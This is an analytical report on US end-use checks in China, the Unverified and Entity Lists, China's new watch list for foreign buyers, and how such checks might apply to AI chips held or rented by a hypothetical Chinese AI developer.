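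Later revisions were smaller. In July 2024, BIS added eight Chinese parties and removed six whose bona fides it had verified, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*. BIS reported adding three more that October and removing one. In April 2025, when it added the five Hong Kong parties, it also removed three Chinese ones. It had verified two of them, PNC Systems and Bada Group, a Hong Kong company. The third, Small Leopard Electronics, had moved to the Entity List.

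BIS does not appear to have revised the Unverified List in the first half of 2026. MOFCOM may have given BIS no reason to add names, but the audits suggest that specialists may also not have been nominating companies whose checks had failed.

### No Chinese company listed for a blocked check

The End-User Review Committee appears never to have added a Chinese company to the Entity List over a check that MOFCOM blocked. The nine Russian organizations added in December 2022 remain the clearest examples of the committee using its new power.

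Small Leopard came closest to being listed under the sixty-day rule. Export Compliance Daily linked its move to the Entity List to the 2022 policy on unfinished checks, but the committee gave a different reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024) says that Small Leopard took part in a transaction with a buyer that BIS later understood to be supplying an Iranian procurement network. The company then "repeatedly engaged in dilatory and evasive conduct" when BIS asked it for information, including after it went on the Unverified List. The committee listed Small Leopard and a closely connected company in Shenzhen because of Small Leopard's own conduct, a ground that existed long before the sixty-day rule.

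The case also shows how slowly BIS can act. Small Leopard spent 19 months on the Unverified List before the committee blacklisted it, even though the company was evasive and had a link to Iran. A company whose check is held up only by its ministry would seem less urgent.

BIS again cited evasion of end-use checks among its reasons when it added 32 parties to the Entity List in September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Announces Addition of 32 Entities to the Entity List* (2025). Evasion is something a company does, so this listing probably also rested on the older ground.

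The absence of Chinese cases may mean that the threat worked. MOFCOM was allowing far more checks in 2023 than before, and the committee would have had little reason to punish a company just because its government was a few months late with one visit. Alternatively, Washington may not have wanted to carry out the threat against China, whatever MOFCOM did.

Seven parties listed in October 2022 were still on the Unverified List in July 2026, which counts against the first reading. If Kurland was right, BIS had listed all seven because MOFCOM did not schedule their checks, and the second deadline had passed more than three and a half years earlier. Officers may have visited some of them since and not been satisfied. But if MOFCOM never arranged the visits, it has kept inspectors out of those sites without incurring the penalty set out in the policy.

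The first reading seems right for 2023 and most of 2024. By 2026 the second had become more plausible, because the administration was holding back other kinds of Entity List additions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including the memory chip maker CXMT, but that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. If Washington will not list companies its own officials have approved for listing, MOFCOM has less reason to fear a new proposal over a late inspection.

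The Entity List was growing more slowly. BIS made 465 additions in 2023, according to GAO, and 142 in 2025, by its own count. But BIS says it granted just 16 new licenses for companies on the list in the last three quarters of 2025, and only in unusual situations, such as when a company was winding down operations in a sanctioned country. The Biden administration had granted more than 2,100 over its term. A Chinese company therefore had more to lose from being listed than in 2022, but was probably less likely to be listed over a blocked check.

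### Officers and reports to Congress

In January 2024, BIS had 11 export control officers at nine posts abroad, including two officers in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. If the Beijing officers did all of the 130 or so checks in the policy's first year, each averaged about 65. Officers worldwide did about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, or nearly 150 each if there were still 11 officers. The comparison is rough, since China is large and some of its factories take a long time to inspect. But it suggests that staffing was not the only limit on the number of checks in China, and MOFCOM's control over the schedule may well have been another.

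Staffing may limit how much officers learn during a check. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a former BIS official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that only one employee was proficient in Mandarin during the official's time at the bureau. An interpreter can help with a conversation, but judging a Chinese company's sales ledger through one is much harder.

Many checks are also very quick. The subcommittee learned that a traveling sentinel team of two agents usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week, or five or six a day including travel. The half-day visits in China that Nazak Nikakhtar complained about were fairly long by comparison. An hour may be enough to find a crate in a distributor's warehouse, but it is not enough to establish how a chip factory uses several hundred machines.

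BIS has grown with little long-term workforce planning. Its enforcement arm grew from 171 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 247 in 2024, according to GAO. Across the bureau, 52 of 585 positions were vacant at the end of that year. BIS last made a bureau-wide long-term workforce plan in 2016 and could not show GAO that anyone had used it after 2017. Congress has since provided money for more export control officers. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026 but does not say how many of the new staff will inspect goods abroad.

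GAO also found that the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which also vote on the Entity List, had trouble seeing everything BIS knew about foreign buyers when they reviewed license applications. BIS keeps its reports on buyers' bona fides on a classified website that few people at those departments can open, and Energy officials said they did not always know that a report existed.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to report to Congress every year on nine subjects, including license processing times, approved licenses for blacklisted companies, and enforcement, which includes end-use monitoring. The report for fiscal year 2025 covered end-use monitoring in one paragraph. That paragraph gave the number of checks worldwide, the split between pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications, and the share that officers stationed abroad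 had carried out. It omitted the results and the number of requests that foreign governments had left unanswered, so a member of Congress could not tell from it whether China was still letting inspectors in.

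## China's watch list for foreign buyers it cannot verify

China now has its own "watch list" for foreign buyers it cannot check. The State Council, China's cabinet, created it in a regulation on dual-use exports that took effect on December 1, 2024. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the full text in *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). The law firm Covington wrote in *China Promulgates New Dual Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) that China's 2020 export control law had provided only for a harsher list, and that the watch list seemed to mirror the American Unverified List.

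### What the regulation lets MOFCOM do

Foreign buyers of Chinese dual-use goods may not change how they use the goods or pass them on without MOFCOM's permission. Article 26 of the regulation lets MOFCOM verify this, and Article 17 mentions on-site verification of end users, which could mean visits abroad. MOFCOM may put a buyer on the watch list if the buyer does not cooperate or send documents by MOFCOM's deadline, and MOFCOM therefore cannot confirm who is using the goods or for what. The regulation does not set the length of the deadline.

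Chinese exporters normally have three ways to ship dual-use goods. A general license covers repeated shipments for up to three years, a single-item license covers one shipment to one end user, and a registration procedure covers special cases such as goods returned to their owner after repair. If the buyer is on the watch list, the exporter can use only the single-item license and must also submit a risk assessment of the buyer and a pledge to obey the export control rules.

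MOFCOM normally has 45 working days to decide on a license, but this limit does not apply to buyers on the watch list. Hamamoto (2026), writing for a company that sells export-screening software, says in *China's Dual-Use Export Control List and Watch List on Japan* that the lack of a deadline can work like an embargo for a business with delivery dates. This seems right for a factory that needs a Chinese part every month, though one with a year's stock can wait.

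The export control list is harsher than the watch list, because MOFCOM can use it to ban sales of dual-use items to a buyer altogether. MOFCOM can add a buyer to it, or move one there from the watch list, if the buyer has broken the end-use rules, might use the goods for terrorism, or "may endanger national security and national interests". The last ground is broad enough to cover almost any company that keeps refusing a check.

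### Differences from the Unverified List

| | Unverified List | China's watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for listing | BIS could not confirm the buyer's bona fides, for reasons outside US control | The buyer did not cooperate or send documents in time |
| The buyer's government blocks the check | Enough for a listing | Not a ground in itself |
| Goods affected | Everything subject to the EAR, though many goods need only extra paperwork | Dual-use items |
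| Licensing | No license exceptions | No general licenses or registration, and no time limit on MOFCOM's review |
| Extra paperwork | A signed statement from the buyer | A risk assessment and a pledge from the exporter |
| Way off the list | BIS completes a check or accepts other proof | The buyer cooperates and MOFCOM finds no diversion |
| Timetable for the harsher list | About sixty days, if a government is blocking the check | None |
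| Who decides on the harsher list | A committee of several departments | MOFCOM |

On paper, the Chinese rule is fairer to companies because it penalizes a buyer only for its own failure to cooperate. But a Japanese company that kept Chinese officials out on Tokyo's orders would still have failed to cooperate, and Article 26 contains no exception for such orders.

Unlike BIS, MOFCOM could also promise a company that passing a check will keep it off the harsher list, because MOFCOM runs both lists. The company might still doubt that promise because the grounds for the harsher list are so broad.

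### Forty Japanese organizations

MOFCOM first published names from the watch list on February 24, 2026, according to *中国による日本向け両用品目の輸出管理強化措置* (2026), a report from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. It named 20 organizations, all Japanese, including Subaru, the truck maker Hino, the electronics company TDK and the Institute of Science Tokyo, according to *中国当局が日本企業・大学等を「輸出規制管理リスト」(計20団体)、及び「注視リスト」(計20団体)に掲載（速報）* (2026), from CISTEC, a Japanese center on trade security. On June 29, MOFCOM added another 20, including the drone companies Terra Drone and ACSL and two nuclear fuel companies. On each date it also put 20 other Japanese organizations on the export control list, among them units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the Japanese space agency and several military research institutes.

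MOFCOM's legal ground for the watch-list entries was that it could not verify the end users or end uses of dual-use items. However, its announcements do not mention any of the 40 refusing a check or missing a deadline. The announcements mostly concern the Japanese government. In February, MOFCOM (2026) said it aimed to curb Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. In June, it complained that Japan had since deployed offensive weapons and launched missiles overseas. The dispute began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi implied that Japan could intervene if China used force against Taiwan.

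Two of the companies on the watch list, Yashima Denki and NOF, expected almost no effect because they did little trade with China, according to Michigan Public's *China restricts exports to 40 Japanese entities with ties to military* (2026). They are therefore odd candidates for a list of buyers that had failed Chinese checks. Jiang and Xiong (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, give a more plausible explanation in *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*: many of the companies' civilian products, such as car engines and chassis, also have military applications. MOFCOM probably chose companies that could help the Japanese military and used the lack of verification as its legal basis.

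In practice, China also penalizes companies for their government's conduct, although its regulation does not provide for this. It demands much more than the United States does under the sixty-day rule. A government can satisfy BIS by allowing a visit to a particular factory, whereas Japan would have to change its defense policy to satisfy MOFCOM, which has not said how much change would be enough.

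The companies can still cooperate with MOFCOM and apply for removal, but JETRO found it unclear how to apply, what documents to send and what the verification would involve. Hamamoto had found no removals by October 29, 2026, eight months after the first listings. BIS, by contrast, cleared 26 Chinese parties within ten weeks of announcing its policy. China has copied the design of the Unverified List, but there is little sign so far that it is using its own list to obtain inspections.

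MOFCOM does not seem to have copied the timetable either. None of the 20 organizations it put on the watch list in February was among those it added to the export control list 125 days later, in June.

### Ten American companies on the export control list

On June 22, 2026, MOFCOM put ten American companies on the export control list. They included Oshkosh Defense, the drone companies Red Cat and Teal, and two rare earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). Chinese exporters had to stop supplying the ten companies with dual-use items immediately, even under deals already in progress. MOFCOM can make exceptions for special needs, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

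MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ten listings were a response to Washington adding more Chinese firms to its list of companies linked to the Chinese military. None of the ten had to fail an inspection to be listed.

The ban also prohibits anyone outside China from passing Chinese-origin dual-use items to the ten companies, much as the EAR still apply to American goods resold abroad. MOFCOM used the same wording for the Japanese organizations on its export control list, and CISTEC warned that the wording covers even a sale between two companies inside Japan.

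Being on China's export control list is less restrictive than a typical Entity List entry, because a listed company can still receive ordinary goods such as steel fittings. But in April 2025 China added several rare earths to its dual-use controls, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in heat-resistant magnets. A listed company that cannot easily buy these elsewhere could suffer as much from the Chinese list as a Chinese laser company does from the American one.

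Carrying out the sixty-day threat is now riskier for Washington. In 2022, the main drawback of blacklisting a Chinese company was that American firms lost a customer. MOFCOM can now respond by cutting an American company off from Chinese materials, as it did in June over a US list that mainly affects business with the Defense Department.

China also has an "unreliable entity list", which, according to JETRO, it can use against foreign companies that break off business with Chinese ones in ways it considers contrary to normal market principles. An American supplier that drops a Chinese customer because of a US listing could be added to that list.

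### What a Chinese company may show an inspector

The 2024 regulation also covers American inspections in China. Under Article 38, a Chinese company must tell MOFCOM immediately if a foreign government requests an export control visit. The company may not accept the visit, or promise to accept it, without MOFCOM's consent. MOFCOM had announced a similar requirement in 2007.

To keep buying American goods that need no license, Chinese companies on the Unverified List must sign a statement agreeing to cooperate with end-use checks. Article 38's ban on promises appears to cover this statement unless MOFCOM has agreed to it.

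The fine for accepting a visit without permission is up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), or up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000) in serious cases. A large chipmaker might rather pay the fine than be put on the Entity List. But in the worst cases the authorities can also order a company to suspend operations, and few companies would want to defy the ministry that issues their export licenses.

An inspector may need more than MOFCOM's consent to see some documents. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law enforcement agency without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. BIS's officers work for its enforcement arm, so the law probably covers records that a company gives them. The law on state secrets, which China revised in 2024, covers secrets about science, technology and the economy as well as defense.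 An optics institute with a few military contracts might be able to show an inspector its American laser but not the log of how it was used.

Sharing sales records could violate the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which forbids anyone to help carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese companies. A memory chip maker that opens its books to prove it has sold nothing to Huawei has arguably helped the United States enforce its restrictions on Huawei. China can penalize companies for complying with foreign trade controls at the expense of Chinese firms, as Covington points out in its analysis of the American rule on affiliates.

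The data and sanctions laws were already in force when MOFCOM began admitting inspectors more freely in late 2022, so they do not prevent visits. They do more to limit what an inspector can learn, especially about where a company's products went. MOFCOM could therefore allow every visit BIS requests while companies lawfully withhold most of their records.

China could also offer to do the end-use checks itself. When MOFCOM certifies the end use of imported goods for a foreign government, the Chinese importer must accept MOFCOM's inspections and can be fined for breaking its promises. BIS would then have to trust MOFCOM's findings, but it sends American officers so that it can verify end use independently.

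### The suspended rule on affiliates

On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's license requirements to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. It added the listed owners' shares together, so two listed companies with 25 percent each were enough. Before then, a listed owner was only a warning sign, and an exporter could sell to an unlisted subsidiary once it was satisfied that the subsidiary was legally separate and would not pass the goods to its parent.

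MOFCOM announced its own version within weeks. In Notice 61 of October 2025, it said it would in principle refuse licenses for buyers on its lists and for their majority-owned subsidiaries, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The notice was part of a much larger package of controls on rare earths.

On November 10, 2025, six weeks after its rule took effect, BIS suspended it for a year as a result of the trade talks, and China suspended Notice 61. The BIS suspension applied to every country, so affiliates of listed companies outside China benefited too.

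The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule expanding end-user controls to affiliates was supposed to return automatically in November 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept it on hold until January 10, 2027. On the day BIS published the extension, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China also extended its suspension of extra tariffs, port fees and measures against 11 companies on its unreliable entity list, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

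The suspension makes a listing less damaging, because a blacklisted company's unlisted subsidiaries can again buy American goods for their own use. It also gives MOFCOM a reason to doubt that BIS will carry out the sixty-day threat. The threat works only if admitting inspectors is the best way to avoid the penalty. If Beijing can get a penalty postponed by easing its rare earth controls, it can keep the inspectors out and settle the matter in trade talks.

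The suspension does not necessarily mean that BIS was bluffing. BIS suspended only an extension of the Entity List, and the companies already named stayed under restriction. According to Mondaq, the list had more than 1,000 Chinese entries by the end of 2025, including over 120 added that year. BIS also got concessions in return for the suspension and kept the option of bringing the rule back. A penalty is useful as a threat partly because the government can suspend it.

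This argument is convincing for companies already on the list but weaker for new listings, because the 2025 total covers more than ten months before the suspension, and the administration has since held back additions that its own officials had approved. MOFCOM can therefore expect the United States to keep most of its existing restrictions but doubt that Washington would add a Chinese company because of a late inspection while the truce lasts.

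## Applying the rule to a Chinese AI developer

No Chinese case appears to have gone through every step of the sixty-day rule, so this example is hypothetical. A Chinese developer trains large AI models at a data center in Guizhou, using 10,000 H200 chips bought from Nvidia under US licenses. On January 4, 2027, BIS asks MOFCOM to arrange a post-shipment verification there, and MOFCOM refuses.

The number of chips is realistic. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

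### The 120 days against a training run

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reported in December 2024 that the main training stage of its V3 model took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Later models have probably taken longer. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI estimated that training runs of more than about 15 months make little sense, because a rival's run started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake them.

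The table covers a two-month run and a six-month run, both starting on the day of BIS's request. The six-month length is an assumption. The timeline allows three weeks for BIS to publish the Unverified List notice.

| Day | Date | The sixty-day rule | Two-month run | Six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 4, 2027 | BIS requests the check | Starts | Starts |
| 60 | March 5 | BIS begins adding the company to the Unverified List | Finished | One-third done |
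| 81 | March 26 | The listing takes effect | Finished | 45% done |
| 141 | May 25 | BIS proposes the company for the Entity List | Finished | 78% done |
| 171 | June 24 | Last day for the committee to vote | Finished | 95% done |

The two-month run ends before the company suffers any penalty. The six-month run has nine days left when the committee votes, and BIS must still publish the decision. BIS could move faster by telling individual exporters that they need a license to supply the company. But neither that nor an Entity List entry would stop the run, because both restrict what others may send the company, and the 10,000 chips in Guizhou would keep working.

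So the threat concerns the next model, for which the developer may want more chips. BIS could improve the timing by requesting the check as soon as the first chips arrive. Installing a large cluster can take months, so the committee might be able to vote before training begins.

### What the threat would take away

Being on the Unverified List would barely affect the developer's chip supply. H200s already need a license, and being listed is not a reason to refuse one. The Entity List would matter more, because officials would probably start from a presumption of denial.

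How much the developer would lose depends on what it could otherwise buy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it eased the policy for Nvidia's H200, and it now reviews applications individually, subject to security conditions. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House records cover licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 through May 2026, with entries marked "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong.

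Beijing was responsible for much of the delay. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries under case-by-case import licenses. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, AsiaOne reported.

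This weakens the threat, because a government that leaves 600,000 American chips in Hong Kong warehouses is unlikely to admit inspectors to get more. The companies are short of computing power and may be willing to accept inspections, but the government decides whether to allow them.

American supply has also stopped for now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that it was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. While the halt lasts, BIS has little to withhold from an approved buyer except the prospect of future sales.

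Washington might also hesitate to end those sales. Under the licensing arrangement, H200s enter the United States before going to China, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them. On $2.4 billion of sales, that could amount to several hundred million dollars a quarter. The Information reported that Kessler pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections (summarized in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). A developer might reasonably doubt that his office would be quick to cut it off over a late inspection.

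### Developers already on the list

Some leading Chinese developers are already on the Entity List, so the threat of a first listing no longer applies to them. Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek have been on the list since 2019, the chip designer Cambricon since December 2022, and the model developer Zhipu since January 2025.

Alibaba and Baidu are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though both reject the designation, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). That list does not impose the Entity List's license requirement.

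Stan reported that DeepSeek was among the more than 100 companies whose listings an interagency panel approved in 2025 but the administration held back. China's Foreign Ministry responded by accusing Washington of abusing such lists, while experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay a positive signal. If BIS asked to inspect DeepSeek's data center, MOFCOM would know that the panel had already voted to list the company on other grounds, and a successful check would not cancel that vote. DeepSeek's best protection is the truce between the two governments, which MOFCOM can preserve without allowing an inspection.

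A listing would still hurt a developer that has no access to American chips, because American networking equipment, server parts and commercial software would require a license. Foreign suppliers might also drop the developer, out of caution or because the entry covered some foreign-made goods. But the EAR generally do not cover software that anyone can download freely. AI developers do much of their work with such software, so a listed developer's engineers could keep using it.

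A developer that designs its own chips can face further restrictions, because it may need a factory abroad to make them. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption for designers based in China and some other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That restriction applies whether or not the designer is on the Entity List, so here too an inspection would bring only partial relief.

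### Domestic and smuggled chips

Chinese chips reduce the damage a listing can do. By August 2026 domestic suppliers were already taking over the Chinese market, according to James, and Beijing was limiting H200 imports partly to help them. A developer that can train on Huawei's chips might accept slower progress to keep foreign officials out. One that has built its software around Nvidia's chips would find switching harder, though not impossible with a year or two to prepare.

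Smuggling gives a listed company another source of supply. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, an employee in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send AI servers to China without licenses. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also allege the defendants deceived inspectors about where the servers were.

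The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The allegations against the other two remain unproven, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

At an assumed price of $50,000 per chip, including the server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips. That is as many as the Guizhou data center holds, and about five times as many as DeepSeek reported using for V3. If the allegation is right, one smuggling network moved as many chips in a few weeks as a large Chinese company took months to obtain legally.

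With smuggling on this scale, a listed developer could still buy chips, though probably at a higher price and without the manufacturer's support. A developer that already has smuggled chips also has a strong reason to hope that MOFCOM refuses the visit, since an inspection could expose its suppliers.

### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese developer can rent chips in a foreign data center and use them over the internet, without owning them or bringing them into China. Until November 2026, US export controls generally did not restrict this. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

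In June 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex paid up to nearly $474 million in advance to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit for rented computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment.

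On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Apex, Megaspeed and several related companies on the Entity List, citing a significant risk of involvement in diverting advanced chips. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. On December 8, prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese executive of working on Megaspeed's behalf to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

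A new rule on remote access took effect on November 19, a few days before the Apex listing. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that later starts serving such customers also needs a license. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts recommendation systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use.

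BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of computing speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 each score about the same as an H200, so together they would total almost three times the threshold. Data centers networked to work as a single unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster between two buildings. A developer could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be enough to run finished models for customers but would be a poor way to train a large one.

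Operators that were already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts U.S.-based companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule may face legal challenges, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

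BIS coupled these requirements with a warning to governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, or Entity List entries for the people and companies involved. Unlike the sixty-day rule, this warning threatens the government's own trade, so the consequences fall closer to the officials who can act. But BIS has not defined how much evasion a country can fail to stop before it counts as tolerating it, so the demand is much vaguer than a request to visit one building.

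The new rule may also have stronger political backing than the old memorandum. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A foreign government might take the rule more seriously than a deadline that a few enforcement officials can quietly drop.

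The location of the chips determines whose cooperation BIS needs to inspect them. If the developer in the hypothetical case also rents 5,000 H200s in Malaysia, BIS needs Malaysia's cooperation to visit them, and MOFCOM has no say. Malaysia has much more to gain from American chips than from shielding a Chinese tenant. Singapore's prime minister said in November that the country was already working with Washington on a mechanism to help enforce the chip controls (The Star, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026).

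### What an inspector would see

If MOFCOM changes its mind and an officer arrives in Guizhou, the officer can determine fairly reliably whether the chips are there. At eight chips per server, 10,000 H200s fill 1,250 servers. Reading one server's serial number a minute, an officer would need about 21 hours to check them all, far longer than the half-day visits MOFCOM has sometimes allowed.

A random sample is much quicker. If a tenth of the servers were missing, the chance that 50 chosen at random would all be present is about half of one percent (0.9^50). An officer could therefore detect a gap of that size in about an hour, if the officer picks the servers and the company gives access to the whole hall. Smaller gaps need larger samples. If 1 percent were missing, an officer who checked 50 servers would find them all present about three times in five.

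It is much harder to check what the chips are used for. A server training a model to translate novels looks the same as one training a model to plan cyberattacks. The company's scheduling logs might record which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long, but an officer could not easily tell whether the logs were complete. Chinese laws on data and state secrets might also prevent the company from sharing the logs. During a one-day visit, the officer would see only a small part of a training run that lasts months.

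An accurate count sets an upper limit on how much computation the site can perform. In the same time, 10,000 H200s can perform about five times as much computation as the chips that trained V3, which helps an analyst judge how large a model the developer could train there. But the limit applies only to that site. The developer may also have Huawei chips in another province, rented chips in Malaysia and smuggled chips in a warehouse unknown to BIS.

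Even a completed check may settle little by itself. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Despite the two governments' cooperation, the company's status remained in dispute for more than a year, and the Entity List entry came 17 months after the check. Singapore's police found no offense, but they barred the chief executive from returning and are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

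### Other ways of checking

American lawmakers have looked for ways to track chips without sending an officer. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometers. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so the round trip to a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

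This method is a good way to find out whether chips sold to a Malaysian data center have gone to China. It would do little in Guizhou, where nobody disputes that the chips are in China. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers of uncertainty, so the method could not distinguish the developer's data center from a military laboratory across town. Beijing could also forbid the feature. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, including possible tracking, in a chip the company sold in China.

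License conditions are a more direct route. Before BIS approves a sale, it can ask the buyer to accept limits on use, keep records and allow visits. The buyer has a reason to comply because it will want another license. The H200 arrangement, in which chips enter the United States on their way to China, would also let officials record which chips each company receives. But MOFCOM must agree to any visit in the mainland, even if the buyer has already accepted it.

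Neither approach reveals much about what a developer trains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check whether a country follows agreed rules on large-scale AI work without exposing its models. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has had little testing. A treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 goes further and would have countries gather their AI chips in monitored facilities.

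| Method | Shows where the chips are | Shows what they compute | Needs Beijing's consent in the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Yes, on the day of the visit | Very little | Yes, for each visit |
| Location check | Within a few hundred kilometers | No | Not for each reading, but Beijing could ban the feature |
| License conditions | Yes, if they include visits | Partly, through the buyer's records | Yes, for visits |
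| Monitoring under an AI agreement | Yes | Yes, if the technology works | Yes, through the agreement |

An agreement would require far more of China than an end-use check does, but China could also gain more from it. American data centers would presumably be open to similar checks, so Beijing would learn something in return, and it would not have to let foreign officials enforce American law on its territory. The sixty-day rule provides neither benefit. It might still help negotiators a little, because officials who have arranged routine factory visits would have some experience with notice periods, escorts and disputes over access.

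### When the threat could work

BIS would have its best chance of completing a check with a developer that depends on computing power the US government can still withhold. Suppose the developer trains its main models on 5,000 rented H200s in Malaysia, and the data center operator needs a license to keep serving it. BIS asks to count those chips on a particular day and to see the rental contract, and offers to renew the operator's license if the count matches the records.

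This request is narrow enough for everyone to tell whether the operator has complied. The penalty would also come quickly, since the developer could lose access to its chips in the middle of a run. An Entity List entry could not cut off chips in Guizhou that way. The government that decides whether to admit the officer also wants American chips for its own industry. BIS could not promise that the developer would stay off the Entity List, but a license for a fixed period is a firmer assurance than most companies on the Unverified List ever get.

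A version of this could also work on the mainland. If Nvidia resumed shipments and Beijing allowed larger imports, an approved buyer might want a second batch of 10,000 chips badly enough to press MOFCOM to allow a visit. BIS would do better to ask about the first batch before licensing the second than to threaten a listing 120 days later. The company would then be asking its ministry to help it gain something, which is close to how the United States obtained access in 2004 and 2009.

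The Chinese government might also admit an officer to a commercial data center that trains shopping assistants. It has allowed visits to chip companies it values highly, and a quick count of licensed chips would reveal less than an inspection of a chip factory's production line.

### When it would fail

The threat is weakest against a project that Beijing considers vital. If Chinese leaders believed a developer was close to building an AI system that could decide a war or transform the economy, they would not trade access to it for more H200s, which they have already shown they can do without. They could move domestic chips from other companies to the project and pay whatever smugglers asked. The developer might survive a listing, as YMTC has, but it would need a steady supply of new chips to keep up with American rivals.

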